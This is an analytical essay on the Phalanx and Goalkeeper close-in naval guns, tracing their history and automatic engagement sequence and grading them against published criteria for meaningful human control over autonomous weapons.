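# Phalanx, Goalkeeper and Human Control: Judging Ship-Defense Guns That Fire Automatically

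## Ship-defense guns and the idea of human control

Phalanx and Goalkeeper are radar-guided guns that protect warships from missiles and aircraft at very short range. Phalanx is American, Goalkeeper is Dutch, and both date from around 1980. Each can find a target, aim, fire and check the result without a person ordering the shot. That makes them some of the oldest weapons in service that fit today's definitions of an autonomous weapon. Supporters and opponents of restrictions on such weapons both cite these guns, and both usually treat them as acceptable.

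### What the guns are for

Navies call this type of weapon a close-in weapon system, or CIWS. It is a ship's last defense against missiles and aircraft that have passed the others. A Dutch air-defense frigate, for example, carries long-range and medium-range missiles, and Goalkeeper is meant to stop whatever gets past both.

This last layer is automated because there is so little time to respond. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, describes a weapon for threats that are seconds from impact, when the response has to come faster than a person can react. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second. According to the naval reference site NavWeaps, Phalanx's search radar identifies a target at 10 nautical miles, and one of its standard rounds is effective out to about 1,490 metres. At that speed, the missile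 would reach the ship about a minute after being identified and about five seconds after coming within effective range. At twice the speed of sound, those times fall to roughly 27 seconds and two seconds. A crew that is ready can do a good deal in a minute, but it cannot assess several missiles one by one in the last five seconds.

### From the Eilat to the first installations

Before 1967 few navies thought they needed such a gun. On 21 October of that year, Egyptian boats fired Soviet-made missiles at the Israeli destroyer Eilat, a former British ship from the Second World War, and sank it in international waters off Port Said (Center for Israel Education, *October 21, 1967*). Fleet air defense at the time concentrated on piloted aircraft, as NavWeaps explains, and warships had little protection against a small, fast missile flying low over the water. Small countries could also afford the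 boats that launched these missiles, so the threat no longer came only from the major naval powers.

The US Navy worked on electronic jamming and on defensive missiles. The early missiles were crude, and the Navy also ordered a last-ditch gun, according to *Phalanx* (2021) on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. Because the need was urgent, General Dynamics automated an existing weapon, the US Army's vehicle-mounted anti-aircraft version of the six-barrelled 20 mm Vulcan cannon. The Navy put a prototype aboard USS King in 1973 and ran full trials on USS Bigelow in 1977, where the gun's radar picked out small, missile-like targets against nearby islands through heavy jamming. Production began in 1978, and the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea received the first production guns in 1980.

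The Dutch company Hollandse Signaalapparaten, now Thales Nederland, began work on Goalkeeper in 1975 and demonstrated a prototype to the Dutch navy in 1979. Its gun, the seven-barrelled 30 mm cannon also used on the American A-10 attack aircraft, is larger than Phalanx's and fires a heavier shell over a longer range. Dutch warships have carried Goalkeeper since the 1980s.

The order of events has some bearing on the later debate. Engineers automated these guns because people could not react fast enough, about thirty years before anyone wrote down a standard of human control for autonomous weapons. The people who drafted such standards already knew that the guns existed and that allied navies depended on them.

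### How widely navies use them

Phalanx is much more common than Goalkeeper, and Kunstmann calls it the most widely deployed close-in weapon. Its manufacturer, RTX, says in *Last line of defense* that it is installed on every class of US Navy surface combatant and on ships of 24 allied nations. Other public tallies are lower, at around 15 foreign navies, and list American exceptions such as the Zumwalt-class destroyers. No worldwide count of the guns themselves appears to be public. The US Army has used a land-based Phalanx since 2005 as a counter-rocket, artillery and mortar defense (C-RAM), at first to protect bases in Iraq.

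Raytheon will keep producing Phalanx under a US Navy contract awarded in September 2025 that runs through 2029, as Seapower reported in *RTX's Raytheon awarded $205 million contract for continued production of the Phalanx*.

Goalkeeper is in decline. The Dutch navy had 16 of the guns when the government presented its replacement plan in January 2021, according to Scott's *Netherlands sets out plans for Goalkeeper CIWS replacement*. In *Materieelprojecten* (2024), a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Defence listed nine ships that carry the gun and called it technically and operationally outdated. Replacement starts in 2027, according to the ministry's project overview, *Defensie Projectenoverzicht 2026* (2026). Only three of the nine ships will get new equipment. Two air-defense frigates will receive a short-range missile, and a support ship will receive the same missile and a 76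 mm gun that fires guided shells. The other six will keep their Goalkeepers until they retire. Two of them are also air-defense frigates, and the ministry does not expect the first frigate of that class to leave service until 2034.

Thales no longer builds Goalkeepers but still maintains and upgrades existing ones (Asia Business Daily, *LIG Nex1 Develops Multipurpose CIWS*). Other users include Belgium and Portugal. In 2021, South Korea's navy operated both Phalanx and Goalkeeper and planned to finish developing a home-built successor in 2027 (Naval News, *South Korea's LIG Nex1 to provide new CIWS-II to ROK Navy*).

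### Why a gun from the 1970s counts as autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The US Defense Department has used a similar definition since 2012. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the laws of war, uses nearly the same one.

Both guns meet each part of this definition when they are in automatic mode, the setting in which the gun fires on any track that meets its preset rules unless a person stops it. Once a crew member activates this mode, the system selects and engages targets itself. Users of the guns and the trade press describe them this way. The U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* states that Phalanx performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and "kill assessment" (checking whether the target is destroyed), and calls it the only deployed close-in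 weapon that can do all this autonomously. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Scott's description of Goalkeeper as "fully autonomous".

These guns do not need modern AI to "select" a target. They compare radar data with a target profile, the set of readings that the weapon treats as the sign of a target. For Phalanx, NavWeaps lists three main tests: the contact must be coming closer, it must be able to turn and hit the ship, and its speed must fall between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. These rules are simple enough that a programmer could write them by hand, and the software did not learn them from examples, as a neural network would.

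The definition therefore depends on what a person does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A drone could use the latest image recognition to pick out vehicles and still fall outside the definition if a person had to approve each shot. Phalanx also falls outside it in manual mode, in which the gun may detect and track targets by itself but a person must order it to fire. Some governments have preferred narrower definitions that would avoid the awkward case by excluding the guns altogether, even though the guns fire without an order outside manual mode.

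### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013, in a paper on British policy which argued that people should keep meaningful control over individual attacks. States began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva the following year, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and many delegations began using the phrase. It broadly means that people must keep substantive control over the use of force, but states have never agreed on exactly what it requires.

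Article 36 called for "meaningful" human control because a person who presses a button each time a light comes on, without knowing what the light stands for, still controls the weapon in a narrow sense. It wanted to rule out that arrangement as well as weapons with nobody in charge.

Three worries lie behind the demand, and they do not all apply to ship-defense guns with the same force.

One concern about weapons that fire automatically is whether their attacks will be lawful. The rule of distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both rules require a judgement about the particular situation, and critics doubt that a machine can make it. Little judgement is needed when a missile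 is closing on a warship in open water, because the missile is an unmanned military object. The remaining uncertainties are whether the radar track really is a missile and what else is in the line of fire.

Another worry is that if an autonomous weapon hits the wrong thing, the commander, the operator and the manufacturer may each be able to say that someone else made the decisive choice. This applies to Phalanx as much as to any newer weapon, since a burst that hits a friendly ship needs explaining whatever the gun was aiming at.

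The last concern is dignity. On this view, it is wrong to let a machine kill a human being based on sensor readings, even when the killing would be lawful, because nobody has considered the victim as a person. The concern does not apply to shooting down missiles, but both guns can also engage aircraft with crews aboard.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of control often sort weapons by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of finding a target and firing at it:

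With a person in the loop, the weapon fires only when somebody orders it to. With a person on the loop, also called supervised operation, the weapon fires by itself, but somebody watches and can stop it. With a person out of the loop, the weapon fires by itself and nobody can intervene.

The labels describe how a weapon is used, so more than one can apply to the same gun. Phalanx has a person in the loop in manual mode, and a person on the loop in automatic mode with an operator at the console. If the operator is distracted, or the missile arrives too fast for anyone to react, there is little practical difference between being "on" and "out of" the loop, even though the console and the stop control are still there.

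### Why the guns usually pass

A newcomer might expect a test of human control to fail a weapon that fires without an order. Most published tests pass Phalanx and Goalkeeper all the same. The grounds are usually some mixture of these four:

Phalanx and Goalkeeper target objects such as missiles, which makes them anti-materiel rather than anti-personnel weapons. They fire by themselves only for a short time, and a person supervises them and can switch them off. They work in a restricted setting, typically the air and water close to a warship, where there are few civilians.

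These grounds are sensible, and together they make the guns very different from such weapons as a drone that flies over a city for hours looking for people to attack. But each ground is also a factual claim about how crews use the guns, and is open to some doubt.

Phalanx's target list has grown to include craft with people aboard. The U.S. Navy credits the current version, Block 1B, which first went to sea in 1999, with the ability to counter small surface craft, helicopters and drones. RTX points out that Block 1B also has control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before engaging it. Visual identification is a real safeguard if crews use it and keep the gun in manual mode against boats and helicopters.

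"Short" could describe either a single engagement or the activation window. An engagement, from detecting a target to ceasing fire on it, takes seconds. The activation window is the whole period for which automatic mode is switched on, which could be hours in dangerous waters. Assessors who look at the engagement will see a tightly limited use of force, while those who look at the window will see a weapon that may fire on something matching its target profile long after the person who switched it on last checked what was nearby.

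Supervision depends on whether a person can notice a mistake and act on it in the time available, which may be very short, by the arithmetic above. The setting also varies. A warship may be alone in mid-ocean or in a busy strait with airliners overhead and friendly ships nearby, and the land-based Phalanx protects bases that can have towns around them.

Several kinds of evidence can help settle these doubts. Technical descriptions show what rules the guns follow and what the crew can change. The published criteria for human control show which features let the guns pass, and whether they would still pass if the criteria were applied strictly. Accident inquiries and combat reports record what happened when crews relied on the guns or had left them switched off. Experiments measure how well operators supervise fast automated systems and how prone they are to automation bias, the tendency to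 accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Government statements and the negotiating record in Geneva show how far states had decided in advance that these guns must remain legal. If the criteria were drawn up to fit that decision, the fact that the guns meet them is weak evidence that people control the guns.

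## What the technical record says about automatic firing

Public sources describe Phalanx in enough detail to trace an engagement from the first radar contact to the end of firing. They give less detail about Goalkeeper, though its sequence is much the same. When either gun is in automatic mode, the crew makes most of its decisions before a target appears. After that, the crew can do little except stop the gun.

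### One engagement from start to finish

Phalanx has a search radar and a tracking radar. According to NavWeaps, whose 2009 account mainly covers the early versions, the search radar turns 90 times a minute and picks up an incoming object at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km). The software then starts a track, a constantly updated estimate of the object's position and motion.

Next, the software compares the track with the target profile. The tests of approach, possible impact and speed measure movement and do not identify the object. An airliner descending toward a coastal airport might be approaching the ship and able to turn into it. Only the speed limits would then keep it off the target list.

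The software ranks the tracks that pass. Phalanx can process up to six threats at a time, and at about five miles its tracking radar locks on to the most urgent. The Dutch gun's computer ranks objects by distance, speed and direction, according to *Goalkeeper*, Simpson's 1989 article in the electronics magazine Silicon Chip. In automatic mode, then, the software rather than the crew chooses the targets and the order in which the gun engages them.

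Phalanx opens fire at about two miles and shoots up to 75 rounds a second. Its radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer adjusts the gun's aim until the rounds meet the target. This makes the fire more accurate, but it cannot show whether the gun is firing at the right target. Software and mechanical stops keep the gun from hitting its own ship. NavWeaps lists no similar safeguard for other ships nearby.

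The software treats a target as destroyed once it vanishes from the radar or its track shows that it has broken up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops. An older U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists ceasing fire among the automatic functions, along with searching and firing. A mistake at this last stage can keep the gun firing after the danger has passed, as happened in a fatal exercise accident in 1989.

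Ammunition limits how long these guns can fire automatically. At its full rate, Phalanx empties its magazine in 21 seconds, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. Goalkeeper's 1,190 rounds would last 17 seconds at the rate Simpson gives. Either gun may stay in automatic mode for hours, but once its magazine is empty, it can't fire again until people reload it.

Goalkeeper goes through the same steps as Phalanx. Its manufacturer, Thales, says the system performs the entire process automatically, including choosing the next target, and keeps searching while it tracks.

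### Modes, settings and displays

The clearest official account of the modes is in the Naval Education and Training Professional Development and Technology Center's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2003), a self-study course for the US sailors who operate and maintain these weapons. In manual mode, the program evaluates targets as it does in automatic mode, but it only displays a "recommend fire" indication and leaves the firing to the operator. The operator can disengage a target with a manual override, but in automatic mode the sequence does not pause to allow this.

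Sailors can operate the gun from a panel near the mount or from one in the combat information center, where the ship's radar and radio information comes together.

In manual mode a person fires the gun, but the computer still picks out the target. How much control the operator has depends on what else they know. The ship's other radars, its radio traffic and a camera picture can give them grounds to disagree with the computer's recommendation. An operator who sees only the recommendation is close to the case that worried Article 36, in which somebody presses a button whenever a light comes on.

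Early Phalanx guns worked alone. The US Navy later connected many of them to their ships' combat systems (National Academies, *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense*, 2001), which gave crews much more to set in advance. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) explains one such arrangement, the Ship Self-Defense System for US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. The system combines data from several sensors and can itself order the gun to fire. All three were engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped to develop the system.

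The crew controls the system through "doctrine statements", rules that officers approve in advance and operators assign to particular sectors around the ship. Each statement sets the conditions for each weapon to engage. In the engineers' published example, the gun fires automatically at an air target found by radar if the target is moving at 500 knots or more and its track is good enough. A statement can also limit the target's altitude or how close its path would come to the ship, but the example leaves those entries blank. For any weapon, the crew can instead choose a semi-automatic setting, in which the system recommends an engagement and a person orders it.

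Five hundred knots is about as fast as airliners cruise. The setting would exclude helicopters, light aircraft and airliners that have slowed down to land. This is a real form of human control, because somebody has decided beforehand what the gun must leave alone. The same example, however, allows fire at tracks whose identity is "unknown". It also seems to require no failed friend-or-foe check before the gun fires, although the matching rule for the ship's short-range missile requires one. (In a friend-or-foe check, the ship sends a coded radio query that friendly military aircraft answer automatically.)

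Whether a track is "good enough" depends on a score for how likely it is to be real. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that kind. If a radar produces one false track every 24 hours, its new tracks start at 1.38. Each additional point means false tracks are ten times rarer. Further detections raise the score, and missed ones lower it. In a dangerous situation, officers can select a "sensitive" response, which lowers the score required to fire. The system then fires earlier, with a slightly higher risk of error.

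The designers also set targets for how rare errors should be. They accepted one false recommendation to engage every x hours, one false automatic firing of the gun every 10x hours, and one false automatic missile launch every 100x hours. Because the value of x is classified, outsiders know that the designers wanted false automatic gunfire to be ten times rarer than a false recommendation, but not how rare they wanted either to be.

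The score filters out only sea clutter, jamming and duplicate tracks. A friendly aircraft would score highly because it is a real object. Prengaman and colleagues treat firing on friendly forces as a separate and very serious case that calls for automatic identification.

### How long a person has to intervene

Prengaman and colleagues put the typical time for a manual engagement decision at 15 seconds. The table compares that with the time available, assuming a missile at Mach 0.9 (about 306 metres a second) or Mach 2 (about 680) and treating the distances in NavWeaps as nautical miles.

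| Stage | Mach 0.9 | Mach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx: from detection at 10 miles to opening fire at 2 miles | 48 s | 22 s |
| Phalanx: from radar lock at 5 miles to opening fire at 2 miles | 18 s | 8 s |
| Goalkeeper: missile flies from 1,500 m to 300 m, under fire | 3.9 s | 1.8 s |

An operator who starts assessing a single subsonic missile as soon as the radar picks it up can take 15 seconds and have half a minute to spare. At Mach 2 the margin shrinks to about seven seconds. Prengaman and colleagues give the example of a still faster missile that covers half a nautical mile a second. It would leave 16 seconds before Phalanx opened fire, a margin of one second. They conclude that a process that waits for a person cannot be used in such a case.

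Those are favorable assumptions. If the operator notices the target only when the tracking radar locks on, they have just enough time to decide about the subsonic missile and too little for the Mach 2 one. If several missiles arrive together, 48 seconds allows three decisions in a row and 22 seconds allows one.

The distance at which Phalanx opens fire is uncertain, because two miles is well beyond the 1,490-metre effective range that NavWeaps also gives. If the gun waited until the missile was within that range, the operator would have about seven more seconds against the slower missile and three more against the faster one.

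For Goalkeeper, reference works repeat a figure of 5.5 seconds from automatic detection to kill against a Mach 2 missile, with the gun firing as the missile closes from 1,500 metres to 300. The figure needs some caution because it appears to come from an old web page about Dutch frigates, not from a published test. The numbers are at least consistent with one another. The missile would cross those 1,200 metres in just under 1.8 seconds, a little less than the two- or three-second burst that Simpson considered enough to destroy one. That leaves about 3.7 seconds between detection and the first shot. The missile would cover roughly 2.5 km in that time, so the gun must have detected it about 4 km away.

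Goalkeeper's 5.5 seconds seems to be the time the system needs for a target that appears very late. The normal warning time should be longer, because Simpson wrote that the search radar covers 30 km or more. With a late target, a person would have less than four seconds to notice, assess and reject it, about a quarter of the time that Prengaman and colleagues allow for a decision.

A veto achieves little once the gun is firing, because it cannot recall rounds already fired. If the operator takes one second to react, Phalanx can fire 75 rounds in that time.

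A veto takes as much thought as an approval, since the person has to judge the same target from the same information. If time runs out before they decide, the gun fires in automatic mode but not in manual mode.

Holding fire also puts the ship at risk, and Prengaman and colleagues' equations can be used to estimate that risk. If each engagement has a probability P of stopping a missile, and the ship has time for M engagements, the chance of stopping that missile is 1 − (1 − P)^M. To defeat a raid of N missiles, the ship has to stop every one, so its chance of success is [1 − (1 − P)^M]^N.

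Suppose, for illustration, that P, the chance that one engagement stops a missile, is 80%, and that two missiles are coming. With three engagements per missile, by any mixture of interceptor missiles, decoys and guns, the ship stops both 98.4% of the time. With two, it stops both 92.2% of the time. If waiting for approval leaves time for one fewer engagement per missile, the risk that at least one gets through therefore rises from 1.6% to 7.8%. This is a strong argument for automatic fire, but only against fast missiles.

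### Boats, helicopters and drones

Phalanx is now also used against slower targets, which remove most of the time pressure. A helicopter flying at 140 knots takes nearly three and a half minutes to cover the eight miles that a Mach 2 missile crosses in 22 seconds. A boat at 40 knots takes 12 minutes. The case for automatic fire is therefore weakest against helicopters and boats. A mistake could also do the most harm with these targets, because they are the most likely to have people aboard.

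Phalanx Block 1B has an infrared camera for slower targets. RTX says that operators can identify targets visually before engaging, but not that they must. The U.S. Navy fact file describes Phalanx as automatically detecting and engaging missiles and high-speed aircraft, and separately lists boats, helicopters and drones as threats that Block 1B can "counter". This wording may mean that a person always fires at the slower targets, but it does not rule out automatic fire at them.

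Some targets cannot be defined by sensor readings. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), a product brochure from the gun's maker, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, lists "small terrorist aircraft" among its targets. A radar can measure a small plane's speed and course, and a camera can show its shape, but neither can show that the pilot is a terrorist. Somebody has to infer that from warnings, radio calls and the plane's behavior.

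A further upgrade, Baseline 2, replaced older radar parts with digital ones and added software that works better against targets on or near the water. The US Navy aimed to have it on all its guns by 2019, according to Defense Industry Daily.

The Dutch navy changed Goalkeeper in a similar way. A parliamentary paper from Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publication service, scheduled the work for 2012 to 2018. The upgrade included new cameras, a new control panel and new software. Army Recognition's *Thales Goalkeeper Passes Sea Acceptance Trials Following Upgrade* (2018) reports that the first upgraded gun detected, tracked and destroyed propeller and jet drones at sea, and that testers repeated the procedure with surface drones. marineforum's *Goalkeeper on the HNLMS Evertsen* notes that aerial drones have been added to the list of targets since the navy first installed the gun.

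The upgraded cameras help operators exercise control by letting them judge a target by more than its radar track. But with a longer list of targets, they will have to make that judgement more often, and about objects that are harder to tell apart than a missile is from empty sky.

Changes from 2025 and 2026 are harder to trace. An upgrade contract that Raytheon won in 2021 could run until September 2026 if the US Navy took up every option. Kunstmann, writing in September 2025, mentioned work to integrate upgrades with Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, and the use of the Phalanx mount for laser weapons. Her article does not mention machine learning, but it is a short overview, so the omission is weak evidence that none is used. Machine learning would affect human control if engineers used it to select targets. A crew can know in advance that a minimum target speed of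 500 knots excludes a helicopter, but it could not predict as confidently what a trained image classifier would exclude.

### The land-based Phalanx

When Phalanx fires at sea, the rounds that miss usually fall into the water, but around a base on land they could hit soldiers or people in nearby towns. The navy's solid metal rounds can travel 5,500 metres, more than three times their effective range. The US Army therefore uses explosive rounds that self-destruct in flight if they hit nothing. These reduce the harm from a miss but do not protect an aircraft that the gun has mistaken for a rocket.

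The land version also relies more on outside information. Separate radars detect incoming rockets and mortar shells, and a fire-control system predicts where they are going, ranks them and passes the data to the gun. It also sets off alarms so soldiers can take cover. The camera helps operators identify and confirm incoming threats, according to RTX.

Aircraft are the main complication, since a base may have its own airfield or lie under civilian air routes. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports how one speaker described the safeguards at an expert meeting the organization held in March 2016. The computer constantly receives updated flight paths for civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out zones where the gun may fire. NavWeaps describes nothing like this for a naval Phalanx working alone. The safeguard depends on the flight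 data, which might not include an aircraft that has strayed from its expected path.

The speaker also argued that the commander still makes the decision to attack, because the commander decides when to activate the system, oversees it and can switch it off at any time. On this account, the commander makes that decision when activating the system, and it covers every engagement while the system stays active. Official statements conflict on whether someone must also authorize each firing.

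Participants at the meeting asked whether anyone would have time to intervene, given how fast the system works. The speaker replied that it operated only for limited periods. That does not answer the question, because a short activation window reduces the chances for error but doesn't give anyone more time to stop an engagement that has already begun. Asked about the risk to civilians, the speaker said that there had been no reports of collateral damage in the previous 11 years. This is better evidence, but it shows only that the safeguards had been sufficient where the army had used the system, and it depends on somebody having noticed and reported any harm.

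Independent test results are scarce. Defense Industry Daily reported that Taiwan dropped a plan to buy three of the land systems in 2020 after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation data existed.

### Gaps in the public record

Friend-or-foe checks are one of the largest gaps in the technical record. NavWeaps states that Phalanx does not recognize friendly aircraft's identification signals. That may be true of the gun alone but misleading about the ship, since the Ship Self-Defense System collects those signals and adds them to its tracks, according to *Fire Controlman*. Goalkeeper reportedly has its own means of ruling out friendly aircraft. Public sources do not establish whether newer Phalanx guns have one, or what happens to the check if a gun loses its link to the ship's combat system.

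The speed limits, sectors and response levels that navy crews use are also secret, and the 500-knot rule is a teaching example from 2001. It is unclear whether the software can prevent automatic fire at boats and helicopters, or whether the crew must remember to choose the right mode.

Navies do not publish records of when their guns are in automatic mode. Standing orders presumably specify who may select that mode and at what level of threat, but they are not public either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the guns typically stay in automatic mode for the few minutes of an attack or for days at a time in dangerous waters.

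## How the guns score on published human control criteria

Several groups have tried to turn "meaningful human control" into questions that a weapons reviewer can answer. Most of their lists cover the same topics: what the weapon may fire at, how predictable it is, how long and where it operates, what its user knows, whether anyone can stop it, and who is accountable for the result. Phalanx and Goalkeeper do well on most of these when the target is a missile and the ship is in open water. They do much worse when automatic mode stays on for hours in busy waters, or when the gun may fire at craft with people aboard.

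### The published tests

In 2017, Article 36 drew up questions for the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons. Reviewers would ask what matches the target profile, including things nobody means to hit, and whether a commander can know enough about the place and period in which the weapon will apply force. They would also check that the commander can intervene and that someone remains accountable. Article 36 set no pass mark, but it suggested that the answers could offset one another, so that a weapon with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on time and area than one with a narrow profile.

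Article 36 belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations. The Campaign's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) divides human control into three groups of components. The decision-making components are that the operator understands the surroundings and the weapon and has enough time to deliberate. The technological components include predictability, reliability and the ability to intervene. The operational components are limits on targets, area and time. The Campaign says no component is sufficient by itself but does not specify which ones a weapon must have.

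Researchers from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, divide human control in a similar way. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) distinguish controls on the weapon's settings, on its surroundings, and through the people who supervise it. They want all three in every foreseeable case, in a mix that depends on the circumstances.

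In 2021, the ICRC called for limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with effective supervision and timely intervention (reprinted in ICRC, 2022). It now wants a treaty that contains these limits and bans outright any weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and any that target people directly (ICRC, 2026).

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looked for common ground in statements and papers published between 2013 and 2021 and found five "facets" of control: awareness, the choice of whether to use the weapon at all, control over the context, predictability and accountability. Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, gives the shortest list in *Taming Killer Robots*, which proposes scoring a weapon on time, geography and "discernment", meaning how carefully it distinguishes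 targets before it attacks. A weapon that scores poorly on one or two would need to score highly on the rest.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey took a different approach and ranked weapons by who decides on each target. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, give his five levels in a slightly modified form:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
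2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets, within goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Higher levels on this scale mean less human control. The international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of technology Tamburrini based their own model on it. Their model would require a person to choose every target by default, as at level 1 or 2, but states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

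### Who has graded the guns

Few of these authors have applied their criteria to the guns. The best-known verdict comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which in February 2020 published answers to common questions about its treaty outline, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who prepared both papers, wrote in the answers that Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defense against rockets, "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control".

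Her four reasons were that the systems operate "within tight parameters", their environments are "relatively controlled", they target munitions rather than people, and a human has an opportunity to override them. The treaty would apply to both systems, but she thought it "unlikely to restrict their use".

Three of those reasons are operational limits, and the override is a technological feature. None comes from the Campaign's decision-making group. Docherty did not say that the operator understands what is around the ship or has enough time to deliberate, though the same paper includes both in its account of meaningful control. She also wrote that switching a weapon on is not enough by itself. The override therefore matters a good deal, since without it the crew's part in an automatic engagement would be limited to choosing the settings and switching the gun on.

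Amoroso and Tamburrini also graded Phalanx, accepting level 4 on the condition that the weapon is purely defensive and attacks only objects. They cite a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that Sharkey co-founded, which defended this whole class of weapons. The committee wrote that such systems repeat a small set of actions in predictable, uncluttered surroundings, pose very little risk to civilians, and operate from a fixed base, which can be a ship. It also credited them with "constant vigilant" human monitoring, which is a claim about crews rather than the weapon.

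Bode and Watts (2021), who catalogued 28 air defense systems, take a much less favorable view in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They found that militaries control the settings and surroundings of such systems, but they saw serious problems in how people and machines work together. They judged air defense systems as a class, and none of the four they studied in detail is a close-in gun.

No verdict is specific to Goalkeeper. Amoroso and Tamburrini list it with Phalanx as an existing autonomous air defense system, and the two guns work similarly enough that the same reasoning should apply to both. Boulanin and colleagues describe existing defensive weapons only in general terms, and Cook mentions Phalanx but scores other weapons.

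The grades in the next table come from applying the published criteria to the technical record. The people who wrote the criteria have not endorsed these grades. The middle column describes the conditions the guns' defenders usually have in mind, and the right-hand column a harder but realistic case.

| Criterion | Missile attack in open sea, automatic mode on for minutes | Crewed craft in busy waters, automatic mode on for hours |
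|---|---|---|
| Target type | Pass: a military object with nobody aboard | Fail on a strict reading: people may die, and some may be civilians |
| Predictability | Pass: simple rules, little else that fits them | Partial: the same rules, but more objects that might fit them |
| Duration | Pass | Fail unless the crew tightens other limits |
| Place | Pass | Fail: civilians are present |
| User's information | Partial: mostly sensor data, and little time to weigh it | Partial: more time, but a more confusing picture |
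| Power to intervene | Partial: a veto of seconds | Pass against slow craft, partial against fast jets |
| Accountability | Pass: a commander orders the mode | Partial: several people share the decisive choices |

### Target type

The anti-materiel label suits the guns' original purpose of shooting down anti-ship missiles, which are military by nature and carry no people. On the strictest ethical view, a person must reason about every use of force, which would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons. Even on that view, Boulanin and colleagues see a possible exception for uncrewed and purely military targets such as missiles, rockets and drones.

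The target profile, however, does not separate missiles from aircraft, and a reviewer who followed Article 36 would have to list everything that could match it. Even with the 500-knot minimum in the engineers' 2001 example, a combat jet on a fast attack run would match. Raising the minimum would not separate the two, because such jets fly about as fast as subsonic missiles. The gun is also meant to fire at such jets, since the U.S. Navy describes Phalanx as a weapon that automatically engages high-speed aircraft.

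The effect on the grade varies widely. The ICRC would ban weapons that target people "directly", which probably does not cover a gun aimed at an aircraft, even though its crew may die. The ICRC's suggested limit on target types would also allow the shot, since it permits attacks on objects that are military by nature, and a combat jet is one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that use data such as weight or heat to represent people. A radar track represents an aircraft, so this ban probably does not cover the guns either. Boulanin and colleagues are more cautious, saying that ethical concerns about attacks on people could extend to crewed military aircraft and vehicles.

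The strictest rule appears in Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the later and fuller version of the two Italian scholars' model. The paper describes Phalanx as unobjectionable when crews use it as intended, to shield against incoming shells and missiles. For targets with people aboard, it calls for a person to approve each attack, even on the high seas, where no civilians are present. That person could check whether anyone aboard is out of the fight, for example because they have surrendered. If civilians are nearby, a person has to choose the target, without exception.

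One gun would therefore need three levels of control. The crew could leave it in automatic mode against missiles, but they would have to approve each shot at an attacking jet far from civilians and select the target themselves if the jet approached among airliners. The software cannot determine which level applies from speed and course alone. To be safe, the crew would have to keep the gun in manual mode whenever a crewed aircraft might approach, which in a war at sea is also when they are most likely to need automatic fire.

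There is a reasonable case for firing automatically at fast military aircraft in wartime. The pilot of an attacking jet is a combatant whom the ship may lawfully shoot at, and a jet on a bombing run may leave little more time than a missile does. This case does not extend to boats and helicopters, because the crew has minutes to decide and civilians use the same kinds of craft. Boulanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about target profiles that could include both military and civilian vehicles.

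Article 36 wanted states to repeat their review when they change an accepted weapon's sensors, computing or connections to other systems. By that standard, Block 1B, which also engages boats, would have needed a new review even if the 1980 Phalanx had passed. So would the links between Phalanx and ships' combat systems, and Goalkeeper's new cameras and software.

### Predictability

The guns score best on predictability. Their firing rules are simple and fixed, so a trained officer can work out how a gun will respond to a given track. They differ from the weapons the ICRC wants to ban as unpredictable, and from machine-learning systems, which Docherty cites as an example of weapons too complex for their users to understand.

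Knowing a machine's rules is not quite enough to predict its behavior because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, that behavior also depends on the machine's surroundings, which can surprise even people who know the program well. An officer who can predict that Phalanx will fire at a track closing on the ship at 550 knots, if the settings allow it, still cannot predict whether a friendly jet will produce such a track that afternoon.

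Boulanin and colleagues ask for reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects where people use it, which is a higher standard than knowing how it works. Knowing how the gun works is nearly enough to meet that standard in an empty ocean, where hardly anything but a missile would fit the target profile, but it falls further short as traffic increases. Kwik adds that commanders should understand how an enemy might interfere with the weapon. There is little public evidence on how current versions of the guns perform against modern jamming and decoys.

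### Duration

The guns' autonomous operation, which defenders often describe as brief, is short if measured by the engagement but may be long if measured by the activation window. If a crew left Goalkeeper in automatic mode for a six-hour watch, the window would be nearly 4,000 times as long as the gun's reported 5.5-second engagement.

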